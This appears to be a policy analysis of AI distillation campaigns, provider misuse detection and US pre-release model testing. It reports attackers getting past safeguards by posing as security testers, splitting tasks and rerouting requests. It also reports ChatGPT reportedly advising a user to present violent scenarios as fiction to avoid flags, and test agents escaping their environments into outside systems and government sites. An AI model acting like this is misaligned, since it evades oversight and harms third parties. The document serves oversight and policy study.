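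The US government added its own accusation on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that the six companies took billions of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording is not an accusation that Beijing ordered or organized the campaigns.

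China rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to "contain" Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Few Chinese researchers think training on American models is wrong, since American companies built those models from other people's writing on the internet. Fortune (2026) made a similar point about Anthropic's complaint, noting that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. American companies learn from Chinese models too. The startup Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model.

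These replies are about fairness and don't answer the security argument that a distilled model can copy a dangerous ability without the original model's safeguards.

### How much did the Chinese companies gain?

The disclosures contain a lot of information about how much data the companies took, but very little about how much it improved their models. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the data and comparing the results. The advisory includes no such comparison. It bases its conclusion that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these show only that the companies thought the data was worth considerable effort.

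Some of the traffic may not have been training data. According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude for everyday programming.

A few of the advisory's details are also puzzling. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Perhaps DeepSeek used them for later versions. The models the advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling include one whose weights OpenAI gives away. These oddities don't undermine the main accusation, which several American companies have made independently, but they are a reason not to rely on every item.

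Outside estimates differ on how much distillation helps China. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap between American and Chinese models could almost double without it. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would about double if China could not follow the United States at all. That estimate also includes the effects of published research, proven methods and smuggled chips, so distillation alone should account for less than Khan suggests. Kyle Chan was more skeptical still. He argued in written testimony to Congress that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

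Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told his staff in July that the company would stop using distillation to improve its models, and he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This is rough evidence that distillation helps companies keep up, but it doesn't show how many months they gain.

Anthropic's new defenses should have provided a better test of how much distillation matters. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced on October 12 that the defenses had reduced the data distillers were getting by around 90 to 99%. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. But the rule on rented chips took effect five weeks after the announcement, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

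### Can the companies stop it together?

Anthropic's defenses mainly restrict access to the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which is especially useful for training other models. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says its false alarm rate is below 0.1%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, the system would wrongly flag fewer than 1,000 of every million honest ones. These measures may reduce Anthropic's revenue by 5 to 7%, and the company has warned that they may stop working.

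A single company can't stop distillation, because a distiller who can no longer use Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. The advisory accuses both DeepSeek and Moonshot of drawing on models from four American developers. It recommends that AI companies look for suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and compare records with each other and with cloud providers. Comparing records matters most when a campaign spreads its requests so thinly that each company sees only a small, innocent-looking part.

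AI companies have a stronger motive to cooperate against copying than on most safety questions, because they all lose customers to cheap copies. Several major American developers pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation. But each would gain by leaving the strict checks to the others and keeping its own revenue. No company has published results from the joint work, and the only large measured success so far came from Anthropic's own work.

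If the leading companies share a list of suspected distillers, an honest startup or university laboratory on that list could lose access to every frontier model at once, with nobody to appeal to. The companies would also be tempted to use the list against competitors. They could reduce both risks by sharing technical evidence about distillation campaigns instead of customers' conversations, and by giving anyone they block a way to challenge the decision. The government can help by clarifying what competitors may lawfully tell each other, and by sharing what its intelligence agencies know about who is behind the accounts involved.

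If the defenses succeed, Chinese companies will have more reason to do their own research, just as chip controls give them more reason to make their own chips. Zhang told his staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that a company relying on it would struggle to overtake the leaders. ByteDance can afford to sell weaker models for a while because it has other sources of income, which some of its Chinese rivals lack.

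## How do companies detect misuse, and whom do they tell?

A company that hosts an AI model can see users' requests, so it may notice signs of a planned attack before any police force or spy agency does. But companies handle an enormous number of requests, nearly all of them innocent, and a careful attacker can make a dangerous one look ordinary.

### Following a suspicious request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The first check is a classifier, a program trained to recognize a particular kind of content, which scores the request and can block the answer. If the classifier misses the request, the model should still refuse. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several other tools, including hash-matching. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it lets a company recognize a known illegal image without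 keeping a copy. Hash-matching doesn't help with newly written questions.

A user who is refused an answer can rephrase the question or start another chat. So when automatic systems flag something, trained staff look at the rest of the conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer review or ban the user. OpenAI is also training ChatGPT to detect warning signs that build up gradually. So far this work covers only self-harm and violence to others, though OpenAI may extend it to biology and hacking.

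Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and they talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, so a reviewer reading one chat would have seen only someone flirting with a chatbot.

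If the case looks serious, investigators search for connected accounts. In one case, Anthropic used shared relay servers to link an account to a group it had already banned. Companies then close the accounts they have found and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

Users can usually appeal a suspension. If OpenAI suspends someone for requesting child sexual abuse images, for example, the notification email includes an appeal link, but appealing does not automatically restore access, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. These suspensions do not yet apply to business accounts or to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

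In most cases, the company deals only with the user. In a few, it also warns the victims, other AI companies or the authorities.

### Why most alarms are false

Very rare events are hard to detect even with a very good filter. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

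The filter catches 9.9 of the 10 dangerous conversations on an average day. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,990, or about 100,000 harmless ones. So only about one in 10,000 flagged conversations is dangerous. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours, a day's work for over 1,000 people.

The company could then run a second check on everything the first filter flagged. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it keeps 99% of the 9.9 real cases and 0.1% of the 100,000 false alarms.

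| Checks | Dangerous conversations flagged per day | Innocent conversations flagged per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | 9.7 | 0.1 | 99 in 100 |

With two checks, one person could review all the flags in a little over nine hours, but the company would miss a dangerous conversation about every five days instead of every ten.

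In practice, though, checks are seldom independent. A thriller writer's question about poison may wrongly trigger two filters for the same reason. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 10,000 false alarms would remain each day, and only about one flag in 1,000 would be real. A second check is most useful when it draws on different information, such as the account's history or the customer's profession.

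The 99% is also optimistic, because someone who is trying to get past a filter can keep rewording a request until it works.

Better filters can still save a lot of work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse images. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while finding just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Each flag was therefore almost twice as likely to be correct.

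The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If it refuses an innocent question, it annoys someone. If it bans an innocent user, that person may lose a tool they need for work, and a mistaken report could bring armed police to their door. A company can reasonably refuse on weak evidence, but it should need much stronger evidence for a ban, and stronger still for a report.

### Knowing who is asking

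A request to find the weak points in a hospital's network might come from the hospital's security team or from a gang planning to extort money. Because the wording could be identical, a filter strict enough to stop the gang will also stop the security team.

Two scientists were using Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of it through by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users.

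In such a program, the public gets a model with strict filters. A researcher who needs fuller access has to show who they are, where they work and what the work is for. The company then relaxes some filters for that researcher and keeps records of how they use the model. It can still block the most dangerous requests. Anthropic applied the same idea to hacking when it released Mythos to selected partners.

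Identity checks work only if the person who passed the check is the one using the account. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of these customers had Claude draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic could not have identified that customer by checking the reseller's passport.

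Attackers can also use a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a model. Their requests then appear to the provider to come from the company that owns the key. Hackers suspected of links to the criminal group ShinyHunters stole one such key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

A verified identity also doesn't show that someone's intentions are good. Another researcher, who planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, worked at a credible institution. Scientists in a state weapons program would often have excellent credentials too, so identity checks are probably more useful against criminals than against governments. The checks may also shut out honest researchers at small or little-known institutions.

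### What the companies have caught

Anthropic detected its best-known case of misuse in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

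Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its output.

Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it was so persistent. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and told the authorities and affected organizations. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. It found signs that they had passed their access to other teams, whose work it could not follow.

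In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions.

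Much of the platform's traffic went through a service with "zero data retention", meaning nobody keeps the content of the conversations, so Anthropic's investigators had little to read. Honest customers, such as a law firm with confidential files, may have good reasons to want zero data retention.

Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code because the request described the change as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not say that the scientists meant any harm, and this kind of research can also help with vaccines. The case is good evidence that people will work hard to get around the safeguards, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon.

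In the third case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket and two kinds of missile, one with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the group and shared what it knew. But the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, and Anthropic does not know how far the rest of the program has progressed.

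In all three cases, monitoring interrupted the work after it had begun. That can still be valuable, because it delays the attackers, warns their targets and produces intelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations, which revealed a much larger effort to silence critics, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned accounts linked to this activity, along with those of romance scammers and people posing as lawyers.

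These reports are an unrepresentative sample of misuse, because companies choose which cases to publish and nobody can count the attackers they missed. Anthropic calls its own selection notable rather than typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is broader, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking during one year. It challenges the usual assumption that investigators can judge how dangerous attackers are by their technical skill. Since AI can supply much of that skill, companies can't safely ignore users who seem to be beginners.

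### Telling other companies

As with distillation, a user banned by one company often just moves to another. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest short replies and a third model to make pictures. Each provider could see only its own part, so Anthropic told the others what it had found.

An AI company can see attackers preparing their tools, but companies outside AI may hold other evidence. Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to build its hacking tools and broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' phones and laptops. Microsoft, which can see what such tools do to victims' computers, had published an account of the same method in July 2026.

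OpenAI (2025) lists several partners for this kind of cooperation, including the Frontier Model Forum, the American and British government testing bodies, and the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety. Sharing is easiest for known abuse images, because companies can exchange hashes instead of the pictures themselves. A plan to attack a power station has no equally simple identifier, so a company may have to reveal what a user wrote to explain why that user seems dangerous.

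### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, five of them students at the local school, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. About 25 more were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

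O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. The company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would report the account. OpenAI also admitted that the shooter had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

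British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. It also argues that one call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. No court has ruled on these claims. Altman has apologized for not alerting the police.

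ChatGPT's answers may have made detection harder. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the shooter, on the second account, to avoid further flags by presenting violent scenarios as fiction.

The filter and the reviewers had found the first account eight months before the attack. A better classifier would not have changed what OpenAI did next, because the dispute is over how much evidence should justify calling the police. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that its threshold was high because reporting too many users could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The concern is fair, because many people write violent things they will never act on.

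Given what was known in June 2025, though, it looks like OpenAI should have reported this case, if trained reviewers read the conversations and recommended reporting them. A human recommendation is far stronger evidence than an automatic flag. Even with a report, the police might not have prevented the attack, and Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that they would have.

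### More reports to the police

OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so the public can't tell how much its practice has changed. The number also doesn't measure how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

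Some reports lead to convictions. OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had described plans to hurt his former girlfriend, and a court later convicted him, according to *Разговорите с ChatGPT може да стигнат до съда*, the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's account of a Washington Post investigation.

In a more troubling case, police in Florida arrested a woman in the fall of 2026 who had reportedly used Claude as a diary and had written threats against a sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged an entry and a human reviewer passed it to the police, but Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not confirmed this. She faces a felony charge under a law that covers written threats only if another person could view them, as Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reported. It is unclear whether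 a private chat with an AI model meets that condition.

Anthropic made a second report within six weeks, about a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company has not published a threshold for either decision. Its policy is to share information in an emergency if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Someone outside the company should be able to check how reviewers apply that policy to conversations, since reviewers may have to judge an alleged threat against their own boss, as in this case.

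### The privacy objections

A company has to scan all conversations to find the few dangerous ones. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that this will discourage people from asking legitimate questions about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. Those discouraged may include the people who most need a sensible answer.

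Governments also use the records that companies keep. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, and disclosed data in response to 62. Requests almost doubled to 146 in the next six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Conversations with chatbots do not have the legal protection of a talk with a lawyer. According to Sega, a federal judge in New York refused to shield a finance executive's chats with Claude from prosecutors, because Claude is not a lawyer.

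Companies can limit the intrusion by having software do most of the scanning and letting only a few people see what it flags. They could also delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep records longer only for accounts with access to the most dangerous abilities. This approach would not have helped at Tumbler Ridge, where the user had an ordinary account. But it suits biology and hacking, because a researcher who asks for special access can agree to closer monitoring in return.

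Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful answers, take emergency measures in a crisis, and publish their safety plans, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. If a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to direct them to appropriate "crisis intervention services". The Epoch Times article objects that the bill does not define these services, so they might include the police. Parliament had not passed the bill by late September 2026, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

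Bruno supports the bill and opposes a rule to report every disturbing conversation, which would invade privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to thresholds that companies set in private, because outsiders cannot judge whether they work. Publishing a threshold helps some attackers stay just below it, but for violent threats, the benefit of outside scrutiny seems to outweigh that risk. For biological weapons, a company could publish the general rule and show the details only to an independent inspector.

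### What banks can teach AI companies

Banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades. In the United States, a bank generally has to tell the Treasury's financial crime unit about a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime such as money laundering. The bank may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. American financial firms file more than four million of these reports a year.

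Banks also face the rarity problem. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. In the previous year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the typical bank that kept track, investigators followed up on about 4% of the reports. The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related work. The institute had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and a report without a follow-up may still help later, when investigators search the records for a name. Even so, all this reporting seems to produce a modest number of useful leads.

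One reason is that authorities can fine a bank heavily for missing a criminal but rarely punish it for reporting an innocent customer, so banks report when in doubt. A broad legal duty to report would give AI companies the same incentive, and the threat of lawsuits since Tumbler Ridge may already be doing so.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. A bank record shows an amount, a sender and a recipient, while a chatbot conversation may contain someone's private fears and fantasies. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, but most AI users have never had theirs verified. Criminals who want to move large sums find it hard to avoid banks entirely, whereas someone whom ChatGPT refuses can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A bank also usually has 30 days to file its report, which is far too slow for a threat of violence.

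AI companies could still borrow the idea of a specialist office that receives reports. Local police officers would struggle to judge a conversation about virus genetics. An office with its own scientists and hacking experts could compare reports from several companies, discard the false alarms, and send police only to the cases that needed them.

American law already imposes a narrower duty of this kind. Online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. This duty is relatively clear because the images themselves are illegal. A duty to report dangerous biology would be much harder to write, since someone developing a vaccine may ask the same question about a virus as someone planning an attack.

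## How do governments examine models before release?

Companies can monitor a model's customers only after release, when an attacker may already be among them. Governments therefore want to know what a new model can do before it is released. The United States has three voluntary arrangements for this: testing agreements between CAISI and five companies, an executive order of June 2026, and the White House accord of September 2026.

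### What the testing agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

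The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before the public can use it, assess it again after release, and do research with the developer. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on leading models that the companies had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.)

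Developers often give the testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks the ordinary version how to make a toxin and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked that time. Someone may find a jailbreak a month later, or steal the weights. The version without safeguards shows how much help that person would get.

Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems. A weapons specialist can then check a model's answers against secret information without showing that information to the company. Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, wrote that companies could not do national security testing alone, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

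According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the testers look for help with making biological weapons, the ability to automate cyberattacks, and agents that act in ways people would struggle to control. But CAISI has not made its testing standards clear. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that it should publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. Otherwise, the public cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a quick one.

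Companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time, according to The Next Web. No law requires them to submit a model, and CAISI cannot delay or block a release. It has fewer than 200 staff and recruits from the same small pool of experts as the companies it tests. Collin Burns left Anthropic to become CAISI's director, but the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his link to a company it was in a dispute with.

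### Britain's access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs voluntary tests of models before release, but most of the companies it depends on are American. In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

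Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only a set of US organizations had it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing a Telegraph report, says the administration had dropped its request by October 11. Testing at home first has some merit, because every extra copy of a dangerous model is another one to protect. But British hospitals and banks face many of the same attackers as American ones, and they lose time to prepare while their government waits. The episode also showed that AISI's access depends on Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'.

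### What the June order provides

President Trump was due to sign a version of the order on May 21 that gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some companies wanted about 14 days. He called off the signing that day, saying the order "gets in the way" and "could've been a blocker", as Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. He signed a revised version twelve days later.

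Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, which is a set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also work out how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
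2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

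Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company gives the government a model on March 1, banks and power companies might receive it on March 31 and the public some weeks later. The order does not set how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The wait could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum.

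The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to find the danger.

The order also rules out reading this section of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause applies only to this section, so officials keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

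The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, although Breaking Defense (2026) described the agency's oversight as the one part of the system that companies cannot opt out of. The NSA must develop its benchmark whether or not companies cooperate, and it could presumably test any model already on sale.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework, and they met the August 1 deadline. On August 4 they briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the framework would not become public, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day.

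Few details of the White House's AI framework are public. It would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It reportedly applies only to American developers' top models and exempts cheaper ones. The August meeting also covered open-source models, and Nvidia staff attended, according to ABC Color's *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), which draws on an Axios report.

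Officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of conversations about the review process, as Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A startup that missed the briefing can't know whether its next model is covered or what it would be agreeing to. Some of these developers may decide not to take part simply because they know too little about the process.

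In September, 28 organizations, from the small-government group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. It argues that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs to see it to write good laws. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy that month, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

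The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Agents that got out during testing

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

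Some of these agents reached government websites. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

Government testing just before release would probably not have prevented these incidents, because they happened while the companies were doing their own tests, possibly before the models were ready for CAISI or the NSA. To prevent this kind of accident, someone has to check how companies handle their models during development.

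### The four layers of the accord

The White House accord of September 29 deals with this problem more directly. Each company that signed it promised four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
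2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

If an agent leaves its test environment and logs in to a stranger's server, the controls should detect this and stop the agent. The internal team should find out how it escaped, and the auditor should ask whether other escapes went unnoticed. If a manager still wants to launch the model on time, the board committee should be able to insist on fixing the problem first.

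Each company chooses its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset a valuable client. The auditor also reports to the board committee rather than to the government or the public. A weak audit could therefore go unnoticed until something went wrong.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These meetings could expose them to antitrust claims, since signing the accord does not exempt them from antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

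The accord set no dates. The companies accepted some at a later meeting with officials, according to a Reuters report in The Standard:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. Its board committee will also "aim" to have met to review whether the company is complying.

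These deadlines make the accord easier to check. By January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, though it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

The three arrangements cover different companies and examine different things.

| | CAISI agreements | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Developers of covered models that choose to take part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
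| Who examines | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA and other agencies | The company and an auditor it hires |
| What they examine | Abilities that threaten national security | Hacking ability | The company's own controls |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During training and use |

### The task force

On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement.

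The White House has released few details about the task force, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes its charter based on media reports. The task force will study biological threats and risks to banking, energy, transportation, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It will also consider civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation.

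The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Clayton has called a timely, comprehensive way of reporting incidents a central priority. He cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force is considering mandatory reporting, and told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

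Scott Kupor, one of three vice chairs, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials hold the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord gives officials no such power.

Some Democrats doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise. The task force's report should help show whether these doubts are justified. A legal duty to report breaches would be a real change, and it would reveal accidents that pre-release tests miss.

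### Who checks the examiners?

Critics of the June order say it leaves too much to the NSA. The NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. For instance, if the benchmark missed an important way of breaking into networks, the test would not detect that ability in any model, and nobody outside would know.

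The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The Next Web reports that the agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos. The NSA therefore has reasons besides public safety to want early access, though that doesn't mean it would judge a model dishonestly.

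The NSA is still a sensible choice to run the tests, because few other organizations know as much about what the best hackers can do. If NIST ran them instead, it would still need the NSA's help. There is a stronger case for adding an outside check than for removing the NSA.

The choice of trusted partners is more open to abuse, because nobody has published criteria for it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently opposes Trump, gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. Early access is also valuable to ordinary businesses. If one bank can use a new model to find its security weaknesses a month before its competitor can, the competitor is easier to rob that month and may lose customers. A bank that is left out should at least be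 able to learn why.

Also, nobody can compel a company to submit a model for testing. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model could legally release it untested by the government. According to The Next Web, companies have taken part so far because it makes them look responsible and may help them avoid stricter laws. They also know that the government can hurt them in other ways, and critics argue that this pressure amounts to a licensing system. This pressure works best on large companies with government contracts to lose, and it may have little effect on a new company with one very good model.

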